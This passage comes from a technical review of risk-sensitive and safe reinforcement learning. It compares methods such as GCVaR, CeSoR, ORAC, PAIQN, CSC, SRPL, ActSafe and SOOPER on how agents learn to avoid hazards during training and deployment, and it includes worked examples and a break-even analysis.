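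A risk-seeking agent also doesn't account for harm that its reward leaves out. Many constrained methods record violations as a separate cost, so an agent that seeks the upper part of its reward distribution ignores them.

Risk-seeking agents can be more evasive than risk-averse ones. In *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Kim and Yun (2022) trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Agents that judged actions by the lowest quarter of their estimated returns attacked more, while agents that used the highest quarter spent more time moving around. The researchers' explanation is that attacking is the best choice if things go badly, whereas a unit that keeps moving may survive long enough to earn more later. "Risk-seeking" in this sense describes an attitude to reward, and it need not produce more of the events a designer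 would call violations.

### Why caution from the start can stall

Greenberg and colleagues built a small maze in which optimising only the worst cases fails. The agent loses one point per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 points for reaching a target. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. An agent that crosses the zone therefore loses 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points on average, which is less than it would lose from the extra steps on the long path. The short path has the higher average return, but the long path is better in the worst 5 per cent of episodes.

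A standard method called GCVaR tries to improve those worst episodes. It runs a batch of 400 episodes, keeps the 20 with the lowest returns, and adjusts the policy using only those. The agent soon learned to avoid the guard. After about ten updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst 20 episodes of most batches, and each of those episodes returned exactly −32. At times, up to half of the training episodes reached the target by the long path, but none of them was ever among the worst 20, so the algorithm could not learn from them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

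Learning then stops because the update weights each of the worst episodes in proportion to R − q, the gap between its return and the quantile. If they all have a return of −32, the quantile is also −32, every gap is zero, and the policy doesn't change.

Training for longer is unlikely to help. Suppose a share β of all episodes has the same lowest return, and β is larger than α. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within n updates, with N episodes per batch, is at most:

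n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the exponential is e⁻³², and the bound after a million updates is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the agent escapes only if a batch contains unusually few of these identical bad episodes, and the share of bad episodes in a large batch is rarely far from the average.

Milder caution need not have this effect. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz (2022) tested moderately pessimistic objectives, which emphasise episodes where the agent does badly, in six Safety Gym environments. Without any limit on cost, these objectives could reduce cost while raising reward, and they improved exploration. A likely reason for the difference is that a moderate emphasis on bad episodes leaves the successful ones some influence, whereas GCVaR discards 95 per cent of its data.

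### Making the hard cases common

Greenberg and colleagues' own method, CeSoR, makes two changes to GCVaR. The first is a gradual risk level. The algorithm starts with α′ = 1, which uses every episode, and lowers it to the target α over the first 80 per cent of training:

α′ = max{α, 1 − (1 − α) × m / (0.8M)}

Here m is the current update and M is the total number of updates. In the maze, α is 0.05 and M is 250. At update 100, α′ is 0.525, so the algorithm learns from the worst 210 episodes out of 400. That number falls to 20 at update 200.

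The second change is to oversample hard conditions. A sampler controls how often the guard appears and how much the guard charges, and it shifts both towards values that give the current agent low returns. To correct for this, the algorithm gives less weight to episodes from oversampled conditions, so an episode whose conditions are twice as common in training as in reality counts half as much. A fifth of each batch keeps the original conditions, in case the agent's weak points change.

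The researchers then tested each change alone:

| Gradual risk level | Oversampling of hard conditions | Result in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Avoids the guard but never learns the long path |
| No | Yes | Never learns the long path |
| Yes | No | Takes the short path |
| Yes | Yes | Takes the long path |

The third row is the most relevant to a change in risk appetite. While the agent was close to risk-neutral, it learned to prefer the short path because that path is better on average. By the time it was cautious enough to reject the short path, it had stopped trying the long one, so it couldn't learn to use it. Starting GCVaR from a policy already trained to be risk-neutral had the same result.

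In this maze, a gradual change in risk appetite could not make up for too little experience of the hazard. The oversampling is a kind of hazard learning that runs throughout training instead of in a separate first phase. Like a hazard-learning phase, it requires some control over the conditions, which is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible elsewhere, for instance by choosing the hours when a self-driving car collects data.

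CeSoR also did better than fixed caution on two other tasks, where the researchers targeted the worst 1 per cent of episodes. In the first, a car has to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds. The driver makes 20 random choices per episode, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of being an emergency brake, so about 4 per cent of ordinary episodes contain one. CeSoR reduced the penalty in the worst episodes by 28 per cent compared with the baselines and avoided the rare collisions that an agent ignoring risk had. GCVaR, which was cautious from the start, did worse than the agent that ignored risk, even on the worst episodes.

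In the second task, the agent rents computer servers to handle requests, and demand spikes about once every 72 episodes. GCVaR kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR normally kept five and added more when demand rose. CeSoR's cost was 17 per cent lower than GCVaR's in the worst episodes and 33 per cent lower on average.

These results are for finished policies. Greenberg and colleagues did not count accidents during training, and oversampling hard conditions could well increase them. Training accidents don't matter much in a simulator, but they would on a real road.

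### Starting bold and becoming cautious

Kim and Yun's agents start out risk-seeking, judging actions by the highest quarter of their estimated returns. The range then widens to all the returns and, for agents meant to end up cautious, narrows to the lowest quarter. The researchers compared these agents with others that used the same underlying algorithm but kept to the full range or the lowest quarter throughout. The table gives the final win rates, averaged over five runs, for five of the eight StarCraft scenarios.

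| Scenario | Always cautious | Bold to cautious | Always neutral | Bold to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 95.1% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| 5m vs 6m | 69.6% | 79.2% | 60.7% | 71.8% |
| 3s vs 5z | 0% | 0% | 42.2% | 60.4% |
| Corridor | 12.2% | 32.0% | 53.3% | 66.2% |
| MMM2 | 0.2% | 60.7% | 4.4% | 51.8% |

Agents that followed the schedule did better than agents with fixed caution in seven of the eight scenarios and tied in the eighth, where neither kind ever won. Agents that stayed bold throughout failed in every scenario.

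The schedule took between 10,000 and 50,000 of the 8 million training steps. Changing the risk appetite over less than 1 per cent of training was enough to turn a team that almost never won on MMM2 into one that won most of its battles. The researchers examined the schedule's length in only one scenario, where longer versions did worse.

*Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim et al., 2023) extended the method and tested it on a hunting game. Two predators that catch a prey together earn 10 points, but a predator that catches one alone loses 2. Predators with a fixed neutral risk attitude learned to avoid the penalty and so never discovered the 10-point reward. Predators on the schedule lost points at first because they kept attempting catches, but then learned to hunt together. Here the bold period did supply experience of a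 bad outcome, because the same action could lead to either the penalty or the reward.

The 2023 experiments also compared teams whose risk appetite followed a schedule with teams that stayed neutral or cautious throughout, using the hardest StarCraft scenarios. The scheduled teams learned faster and won more often in most of these scenarios. Longer schedules helped in the hardest scenarios but worsened results in an easy one.

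The researchers also analysed how far the value estimates lag behind a changing risk appetite. In their idealised analysis, the effect of each past change is multiplied by γ at every update, so with γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of it remains after 100 updates. The estimates therefore stay close to correct if the agent changes its appetite slowly, but after an abrupt switch it acts for a while on estimates for its old appetite.

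These two studies and Greenberg and colleagues' maze compare a schedule directly with a fixed cautious setting. The schedule alone usually helped in StarCraft but did not find the safe path in the maze, perhaps because failures are much rarer there. A weak StarCraft team loses constantly, so it sees plenty of failures whatever its risk appetite. The maze's guard appears in only a fifth of episodes, and an agent that judges by averages learns to accept the payments. Hazards in robotics are often more like the guard, so StarCraft win rates are weak evidence of how a schedule would handle them.

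### Exploring optimistically for a cautious policy

An agent can also collect data with a bold policy while it trains a separate, cautious one to deploy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) adds a more optimistic exploration policy to WCSAC, the single-phase method that limits the CVaR of its safety cost. The resulting method, ORAC, still trains the same kind of cautious policy as WCSAC.

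ORAC has several critics for reward and several for cost. When exploring, it uses a reward estimate above the critics' average and a cost estimate below their average, which favors actions on which the critics disagree. Suppose the limit on cost is 5 and two critics estimate the worst-case cost of a path at 4 and 8. The average is 6, which is over the limit, so the cautious policy avoids the path. The average minus one standard deviation is 4, which is under the limit, so the exploring policy gives the cost less weight and is more likely to try the path. If the true cost is 4, the new data will correct the overestimate.

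This addresses the bias Denrell described, in which a learner never revisits an option it has wrongly rated as bad. The exploring policy stays close to the cautious one, and the permitted difference between them shrinks to zero by the end of training.

McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in a version of the guarded maze with a separate safety cost. The short path costs 2 without the guard and 20 with the guard, and the long path always costs 4. If the guard appears in 15 per cent of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit of 5. In the worst 5 per cent of episodes, the short path costs 20, so a cautious agent would accept only the long path. The table shows how many of ten training runs ended with the long path.

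| Chance of a guard | Constrained by average cost | WCSAC (cautious exploration) | ORAC (optimistic exploration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 8 |

WCSAC and ORAC used the same number of cost critics and trained the cautious policy in the same way, so this comparison isolates the effect of the exploration method. McCarthy and colleagues attribute WCSAC's failures to overestimating the cost of the long path. The maze had a small bonus in one corner to help draw the agents towards that path.

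The gains were smaller on harder tasks. In a Safety-Gymnasium task where a robot has to reach a goal among obstacles, the average cost of the worst half of episodes was limited to 10. ORAC and WCSAC both met this limit, with rewards of 34.2 and 33.8. In a task with moving obstacles, ORAC met the limit with a worst-half cost of 9.6, while WCSAC exceeded it with 11.9, at a similar reward. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In a simulated building where the agent has to prepare for power cuts, ORAC earned noticeably more reward than WCSAC, and both stayed within their worst-case limit.

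ORAC aims to produce a safe policy at deployment but does not guarantee safety during training. McCarthy and colleagues leave safer exploration to future work. An engineer who can't tolerate crashes on the real machine would still have to run ORAC in simulation.

*On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (Nauman and Cygan, 2024) divides the work similarly. An optimistic policy collects the data, and a pessimistic one supplies the learning targets and is used for evaluation. This method learned faster and performed better than soft actor-critic on walking and manipulation tasks. The study examined reward, not safety, but its results suggest that optimistic data collection and cautious evaluation don't need separate phases.

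### When optimism follows the noise

Optimistic exploration is meant to send the agent where it lacks knowledge, but the spread of a learned return distribution reflects both the agent's lack of data and the environment's randomness. Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pitfall of Optimism* that an agent that treats the whole spread as a reason to explore will collect biased data.

Their main example is an earlier method called DLTV, which picks the action with the highest value of:

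average return + c × √(log t / t) × spread of the upper half of the returns

Here t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant. Suppose one action always earns 5, and another earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. After thousands of tries the agent has nothing left to learn about either, but the second action still gets a bonus for its spread. The factor √(log t / t) falls from 0.21 at step 100 to 0.03 at step 10,000, which shrinks the bonus for every action at once, including those the agent has hardly tried.

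This bias doesn't reliably lead the agent to hazards either. DLTV's bonus depends only on the spread above the median, so the cliff route, with returns of −30, 5, 5, 5 and 5, gets no bonus. An agent that explores this way may collect a lot of data on harmless gambles and very little on rare disasters.

Cho and colleagues propose randomising the attitude to risk. At each step, their agent draws a new set of weights for the quantiles, so it sometimes seeks risk and sometimes avoids it. The weights affect only which actions it chooses, and its learning targets use the undistorted returns. The weights can move the average only up to a limit, which shrinks during training. The researchers prove that the agent still converges to the policy with the best average return if the limit shrinks suitably. Their method outperformed other distributional methods across 55 Atari games.

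The criticism is strongest for agents that stay optimistic for a long time. The StarCraft agents were optimistic only early in training, and the 2023 version did better than DLTV in the hunting game and the hardest StarCraft scenarios. Cho and colleagues' agents also end up risk-neutral, so their results don't show whether randomised exploration produces better data for a cautious policy.

### Varied attitudes in training, mild caution in deployment

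Another method, PAIQN, combines random risk attitudes during training with caution afterwards (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*). As in Cho and colleagues' method, the agent draws random weights for its quantiles whenever it uses its estimates to choose an action. The variation fades quickly. With the settings for the boat task below, the weights are almost entirely random for about the first 5,000 steps, and the random part falls to about a tenth by step 50,000.

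At deployment, the agent scores each action by the least favourable set of weights within a fixed distance of equal weighting. When that distance is small, the score is roughly the average return minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. The boat's setting subtracts about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is much milder than judging actions by the worst quarter of their returns.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated boat that has to reach a goal among obstacles and hidden whirlpools. The comparison agent, an ordinary IQN, was risk-neutral throughout training. The table gives success rates over 150 layouts at the hardest level.

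| How the agent judges actions at deployment | Ordinary IQN | PAIQN |
|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter of returns | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| Worst half | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| Average | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| Least favourable weights nearby | not reported | 86.7% |

Each row holds the deployment rule fixed and changes only the training. When both agents chose actions by their average return, varied training raised the success rate by 9 points. The mild caution at deployment added another 4 points (six of 150 layouts) and cut collisions from 18.0 to 13.3 per cent. Varied training helped most when the agent chose actions by the worst half of returns, where the ordinary IQN failed more than half the time.

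Strong caution made the boat far less safe. PAIQN agents that used only the worst quarter of returns collided or left the permitted area in 90.7 per cent of layouts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agents ignoring the other three-quarters of what they had learned.

In a second task, a simulated drone flew through cluttered rooms. PAIQN with mild caution reached its goal in 84.3 per cent of episodes, against 70.2 per cent for an ordinary IQN with the best fixed risk level. Its collision rate was no lower, at 7.0 per cent against 6.2 per cent. The gain came from a drop in flights that ended in neither success nor a collision, from about 24 per cent to 9 per cent.

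These experiments compare fixed levels of caution at deployment. None of the boats was cautious throughout training, so the experiments don't show whether varied training is better than early caution. All the tests were simulated.

### Letting the agent set its own risk level

A schedule fixed in advance can't respond to what the agent has learned. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) therefore chose the risk level at every step according to how familiar the current state was. In simulated walking tasks, this cut failure rates by up to a factor of seven compared with agents that ignored risk or accounted for it in other ways.

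In *DRL-ORA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust how cautious the agent is about what it doesn't know. They train several networks and treat differences between the networks' estimates as a sign of missing data. This avoids some of the confusion that Cho and colleagues describe, because networks with plenty of data should give similar estimates of an action's average return even when individual returns vary widely.

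For each action in each state, the agent then looks for the risk level that would have kept its estimate steadiest so far. The available levels run from strong caution (CVaR at 0.1) to neutral. Suppose that over three updates the pessimistic estimate for an action is 9, 4 and 7, while the average estimate is 8, 7.5 and 8. The pessimistic estimate has changed by 8 in total and the average by 1, so the agent moves towards the average. The rule doesn't take violations into account, so a steady estimate is not necessarily a safe one.

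Before testing the full method, Wu and colleagues compared fixed risk levels with hand-made schedules on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The best schedule began cautiously at α = 0.1, rose to 0.9, and returned to 0.1, whereas Oh and colleagues' schedules began boldly. Wu and colleagues reason that early caution protects an agent that knows nothing about its environment, and that boldness helps once it has some experience. In their drone and packing tasks, however, the adaptive agent started close to neutral and became more cautious later. These results do not suggest that a single order suits every task.

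The drone had to reach a target among obstacles, and Wu and colleagues ran 500 tests at each density. TOP is an earlier adaptive method that adjusts its optimism between episodes according to changes in reward. Each cell gives the success rate, then the collision rate.

| Method | 2 obstacles | 6 obstacles | 12 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed caution (α = 0.5) | 88% / 5% | 70% / 15% | 48% / 32% |
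| Fixed neutral (α = 1) | 88% / 4% | 74% / 10% | 52% / 25% |
| TOP | 90% / 1% | 78% / 5% | 60% / 26% |
| DRL-ORA with CVaR | 92% / 6% | 81% / 13% | 64% / 28% |

DRL-ORA had more successes than fixed caution at every density, and fewer collisions at the two higher ones. But TOP's success rate was within 4 percentage points of DRL-ORA's at every density, and it collided less often. The fixed neutral agent also collided less often than DRL-ORA, although it reached the target less often. For an engineer mainly concerned with violations, the fixed neutral agent was therefore a safer choice than DRL-ORA, which changed its risk level.

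## When does a single training phase do as well?

Single-phase methods can produce agents that almost never fail in tests, and some also reduce failures during training. But the methods with the strongest safety guarantees during training start with a policy that is already safe, and obtaining that policy may have required an earlier phase. No experiment on the five methods below compares a single phase with a separate hazard-learning phase given equal data and equal total violations. The choice therefore depends partly on how many violations each approach causes and how serious each violation is.

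### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a safety critic that deliberately overestimates risk, and use it to filter actions from the first episode. Their method, CSC, needs only a signal that marks each failure. The critic minimises:

loss = α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

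The last term fits the critic to its usual recursion. The term with α raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for recorded actions.

Suppose the record contains actions A and B equally often in some state, but the current policy picks A 80 per cent of the time. With α = 0.5 and a lookup table, one exact update puts the hazard estimate for A 0.3 above its target and the estimate for B 0.3 below. The average error, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18. The critic is therefore pessimistic about the policy's choices on average, but it can underestimate the hazard of an action that the policy picks less often than it appears in the record.

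At each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and looks for one with an estimated risk at or below a threshold. If there is none, it takes the least risky candidate. The threshold is:

ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − failure rate in the previous round of training)

χ is the permitted chance of failure per episode. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 5 per cent and a previous failure rate of 3 per cent, the threshold ε is only 0.0002. The algorithm initially sets the previous failure rate equal to the limit, so the first threshold is zero. The filter is therefore very strict at the start, when the critic is untrained.

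Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate of each updated policy is at most:

χ + sampling error − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) γM / (1 − γ)²

Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits how much the policy can change in one update, and M is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. The failure rate stays below χ if the overestimate outweighs the last term and the sampling error.

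The researchers can't calculate M before an update, so they use its largest possible value, 2. Even with no sampling error, Δ must then exceed 2√(2δ)γ / (1 − γ). With their experimental settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this threshold is about 28. No overestimate can be that large, because the critic's estimates never exceed 1. The failure rate may still stay below χ if M is small, but the theorem does not guarantee it at these settings.

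The proof also assumes that every action passes the filter, whereas the working version takes an action even when none passes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the limit does not hold early in training, while the critic is inaccurate. Even with χ set to zero, their agents had quite a few failures. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

The researchers tested CSC on five simulated tasks, including one in which a robot arm pushes a block without toppling it. CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. The researchers plotted cumulative failures throughout training, which is the right measure for judging a single phase. But none of the baselines had a separate hazard-learning phase. The researchers cited SQRL, which appeared at about the same time, but did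 not test it.

Another experiment suggests that CSC benefits from earlier hazard data. In a car navigation task, the researchers gave each method 1,000 transitions labelled safe or unsafe, about two full episodes' worth. Every method failed less often with this data than without it, and CSC made particularly good use of it. However, the agents given this data had more to learn from, and their failure counts exclude any failures that occurred while it was being collected.

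### Showing the agent how close danger is

CSC prevents failures by blocking actions, but too much caution can stop an agent from learning its task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, a DQN had to cross an island without stepping into the water. Early penalties led it to give low values to every state, and it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When its input also included the distance to the nearest water, the DQN explored widely and learned to reach the goal.

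Their method, SRPL, learns a similar measure during ordinary training. After each episode, it labels every state with the number of steps until the next unsafe state, or with a fixed maximum if the episode contained none. A network learns to predict the distribution of these numbers for each state, and the agent receives the prediction as part of its input. SRPL does not block actions itself. It doesn't need a safe starting policy or earlier data, but it does need a way to recognise unsafe states when they occur.

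The researchers added SRPL to several constrained methods. The table shows results for two of them, CPO and CRPO, averaged over five runs. The first task is turning a pen in a robot hand, and the second is driving in traffic.

| | CPO | CPO with SRPL | CRPO | CRPO with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen: drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 | 5,752 | 4,626 |
| Pen: final return | 4,154 | 7,176 | 7,893 | 8,800 |
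| Driving: total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 | 2,966 | 2,889 |
| Driving: final success rate | 9% | 47% | 22% | 53% |

Each pair uses the same algorithm, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra input. Better information about hazards improved both safety and task performance without a separate training phase. However, even the best agent dropped the pen more than 4,600 times, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a fragile object.

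The same paper comes close to testing a hazard-learning phase directly. The researchers trained the distance model on a task where a robot presses buttons, then reused it on one where the robot moves to a goal. When they froze the model, final performance was worse than with a model learned from scratch, because the hazards are placed differently in the two tasks. Letting the reused model continue learning gave similar final performance to learning from scratch, and the agent met its cost limit sooner. This comparison keeps the algorithm and the target task the same, but it doesn't count the costs incurred on the button task.

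### Expanding a set of safe policies

A stronger guarantee requires more knowledge at the start. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agent has at least one policy already known to be safe. It also requires a model of the environment with calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the true behaviour lies within the model's stated range with a known high probability. The proof also assumes smooth dynamics and a known cost function.

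ActSafe runs a policy only if its expected cost is within the limit under every model that is still plausible. Suppose the limit is 25 and five models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 19 and 28 for a new policy. The average is 18.4, but the agent rejects the policy because one model predicts 28. The agent can try the new policy later if data from policies it already accepts narrow the predictions to between 15 and 19.

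ActSafe trains the agent in two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the task and chooses acceptable policies that take it where its model is least certain. This reduces the uncertainty and makes more policies acceptable. In the second, it pursues the task reward. Although exploration is a separate stage, the same cost limit applies in both, so the agent learns about hazards from safe behaviour.

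On two small control tasks, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that relied on the average prediction incurred safety costs but reached a higher final reward.

ActSafe's starting assumptions are harder to meet when the agent learns from camera images. A network with random initial weights can't ensure safety without prior knowledge, so As and colleagues gave each method a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5 per cent of all the data, in which violations carried no penalty. After that, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the baselines and a slightly lower reward than one of them.

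The warm-up serves much the same purpose as a hazard-learning phase, but every method had one, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

Another test suggests that reckless exploration isn't always informative. In a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, the researchers replaced ActSafe's exploration with random actions. The random agent could explore unsafely, but it learned a worse model and performed worse at the task. Exploring only for task reward also did poorly when rewards were sparse. As Massiani and colleagues showed, greedy exploration can find the hazards that matter to a fixed policy, but may not find a distant reward.

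### Falling back on an existing policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that combines exploration and task learning in a single stage. SOOPER needs a calibrated model and a safe starting policy, called the prior. The prior can be slow or clumsy as long as it is safe, and it may come from a simulator or recorded data.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the prior takes over after that action. The agent may take the action if the total is below the budget; otherwise, the prior takes over. For example, ignoring the discount, if the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4, it can take an action with an estimated remaining cost of 3. An estimate of 7 would bring the total to 11, so the prior would take over. Like DEA-RRL, SOOPER evaluates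 an action using the policy that would take over, rather than the task policy still in training.

SOOPER trains the task policy inside its learned model, where violations are harmless. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior would have to take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would go on to earn. The agent therefore learns to keep control when it can safely do better itself. Without these early endings, it continued to incur high costs in two tasks. This design addresses a problem with some safety filters, where the task policy never learns to manage without them.

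The agent also receives a bonus for visiting places where its model is uncertain, which replaces ActSafe's first stage. Wendl and colleagues argue that a separate exploration stage wastes effort on a policy unrelated to the task, and that the agent can perform arbitrarily badly until the stage ends. They prove that the total reward SOOPER loses relative to the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. But they did not run ActSafe as a baseline, so they have no experimental evidence that one stage is better than two.

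In five simulated tasks, the agents started with a prior trained under different dynamics. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit on every task. It was also trained on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its prior while staying within the limit.

SOOPER trains on the car in a single phase, but its prior was trained earlier in a simulator. All the baselines in the simulated tasks started with the same prior, and the published costs cover only the target environment. Besides keeping the agent safe, the prior helped it learn. In a harder navigation task, an agent that used the prior as a fallback but learned its task policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. When the task policy also started from the prior, the agent learned much faster.

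### Combining task value and safety value

The method of Rao and colleagues needs no safe starting policy. Beyond training the task policy and safety critic together, it combines their estimates in a joint operator, a single rule for updating the value of each action. When γ is close to 1, the rule is approximately:

value = min{reward now + value of what follows, K × safety margin}

The safety margin is the smallest margin the current policy is expected to keep, and K scales it relative to the reward. Suppose a short route would earn 50 but has a margin of −0.05, which means a collision, while a longer route would earn 30 with a margin of 0.2. With K = 1,000, the short route's value is min{50, −50} = −50 and the longer route's is min{30, 200} = 30, so the agent takes the longer route.

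If K is too small, the margin also limits the value of safe routes. With K = 10, the long route is worth only 2, and the agent would prefer a safe route that earned 5 with a margin of 0.5. Rao and colleagues calculate how large K must be to avoid this. With rewards of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a margin that never falls below 0.1, K = 1,010 is enough. Very large values can make training unstable, so in practice the researchers tune K by hand.

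This method needs a continuous safety margin and a full view of the state, which are hard to obtain outside a simulator. Its theory covers the finished policy, but safety during training would also require a safe starting point and a safe way to explore, which the method does not assume.

The experiments used 11 simulated control tasks in which an adversary disturbed the agent. After training, the joint policy had an average cost of at most 0.03 per episode on every task. The baseline closest to a separate phase was a safety filter, because engineers usually train such filters before the task and without regard to it. The filter overrides the task policy only when it is about to leave the safe region. The joint policy earned 1.1 to 3.6 times as much reward as the filter on ten tasks and almost the same reward on the eleventh. Its cost was lower on four tasks, higher on two and the same to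 two decimal places on five.

These results favour joint training over a filter, but the two methods also differ in how they use the safety estimate. The filter intervenes at the last moment, while the joint policy can plan a route that avoids the danger. The costs also come from test episodes, so they don't show which method caused fewer violations in total.

### What a single phase needs at the start

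| Method | Required in advance | Guarantee about safety during training |
|---|---|---|
| CSC | A signal for each failure | A bound on the chance of failure, which does not hold early in training |
| SRPL | A way to recognise unsafe states | None |
| ActSafe | A safe policy and a calibrated model | With high probability, expected cost within the limit in every episode |
| SOOPER | A safe policy and a calibrated model | With high probability, expected cost within the limit in every episode |
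| Joint operator | A continuous safety margin and full view of the state | None |

An engineer who already has a safe but slow controller can use it as the prior and may have little need for a separate phase. Without such a controller, the engineer has to accept failures early in training or get the missing knowledge elsewhere.

### Which violations count

Results for two-phase and single-phase methods are hard to compare because many papers start counting violations only after the hazard-learning phase. SQRL's fall rates leave out falls during practice, and Recovery RL's scores, including those in its pretraining ablation, leave out the staged violations. The totals for CSC and SRPL include failures from the agent's first episode on the task, when it has learned the least.

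The omitted violations can be numerous. In the SRPL experiments, CPO with SRPL incurred about 1.53 units of cost per 100 steps on the button task and 1.49 on the goal task, or about 15,300 and 14,900 units over a million steps on each. If costs in both tasks matter equally, training a model on the button task for that long would incur more cost than the model could save on an equally long goal task, even if it prevented every violation there. The training could still be worthwhile if the engineers reused the model on several tasks, or if failures on the button task did little harm.

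### A break-even calculation

Suppose a hazard-learning phase causes 1,000 violations, each doing 1 unit of harm. During deployment, it prevents 2 violations per 100 episodes compared with a single-phase agent, and each of those would have done 20 units of harm. The phase causes 1,000 units of harm and prevents 2 × 20 / 100 = 0.4 units per episode, so it takes 1,000 / 0.4 = 2,500 episodes to prevent as much harm as it caused.

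The result depends heavily on the cost of a practice failure:

| Cost of each practice failure | Cost of the phase | Episodes to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (nearly free) | 10 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 250 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 20 (same as a real failure) | 20,000 | 50,000 |

In the last row, the phase has to prevent as many violations as it caused. That could make sense for a fleet, since 1,000 robots sharing a critic would reach 50,000 episodes after 50 each, but it would rarely be worthwhile for a single robot.

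Failures in simulation do almost no harm, but engineers could also train the single-phase agent in the simulator first, which might reduce the two-phase method's advantage of 2 fewer violations per 100 episodes.

Extra caution can also reduce the saving. If a critic trained on reckless behaviour makes the agent refuse safe actions, and the lost reward is worth 0.1 units per episode, the net saving falls to 0.3 units and the break-even point rises to about 3,333 episodes. If the lost reward is worth 0.4 units or more, the phase never breaks even.

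The calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts, but a single-phase agent that continues to learn may catch up. If the advantage starts at 0.4 units per episode and halves every 1,000 episodes, its total never exceeds about 577 units. A phase that loses 1,000 units would never break even, while one that loses 10 would still do so after about 25 episodes.

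## Can hazards be learned without entering them?

A hazard-learning phase would be much easier to justify if it caused no violations. Researchers have tried replacing real failures with human judgements of imagined behaviour, written descriptions of the hazard, or general caution in unfamiliar situations. Each approach reduced violations in simulated tests, often by a large factor, but the agents usually earned less reward. Most of the methods also still relied on some real failures, or risked them while collecting data.

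### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST. The agent first uses recorded behaviour to learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state. The method uses this model to generate hypothetical trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of classifiers trained on these labels serves as the reward model. If an unsafe step is worth −10 and a neutral one 0, a step with a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe and an 80 per cent chance of being neutral scores −2. The finished agent uses both models to plan its actions.

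Most random trajectories would teach the classifiers little. ReQueST therefore searches for behaviour that the classifiers disagree about, behaviour they rate highest (which may expose mistakes), behaviour they rate lowest (which adds unsafe examples), and behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. Each search maximises:

usefulness of the trajectory + λ × log(probability of the trajectory under the model)

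The weight λ controls realism. When λ is 0, a trajectory can jump between places that no action connects.

In the main safety test, an agent moved around a square map with a goal near the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. During training it started in the lower left corner, so it rarely came near the trap. In the test it started in the upper right corner and had to go around the trap. Two baselines collected labels only for steps the agent had taken in training. They detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents crashed about 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, although the agent had not visited any, and its agent never entered the trap.

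This shows that imagined states can fill gaps in coverage, but it hardly tests the dynamics model. Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should work best, so the queries could place the agent anywhere on the map. A simulated user who knew the trap's location labelled them. In a car-racing game with camera images, ReQueST did best when every query had to follow the dynamics model. A person might struggle to interpret an impossible scene in that game.

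Reddy and colleagues collected the dynamics model's training data with random policies, which can also cause violations. They argue that one model can serve many later tasks, which reduces the number of violations per task, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace the random data.

### Testing the idea with people and a cliff edge

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced both the random exploration and the simulated user with people. Their agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, in a 3D arena that it saw only through a first-person camera. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

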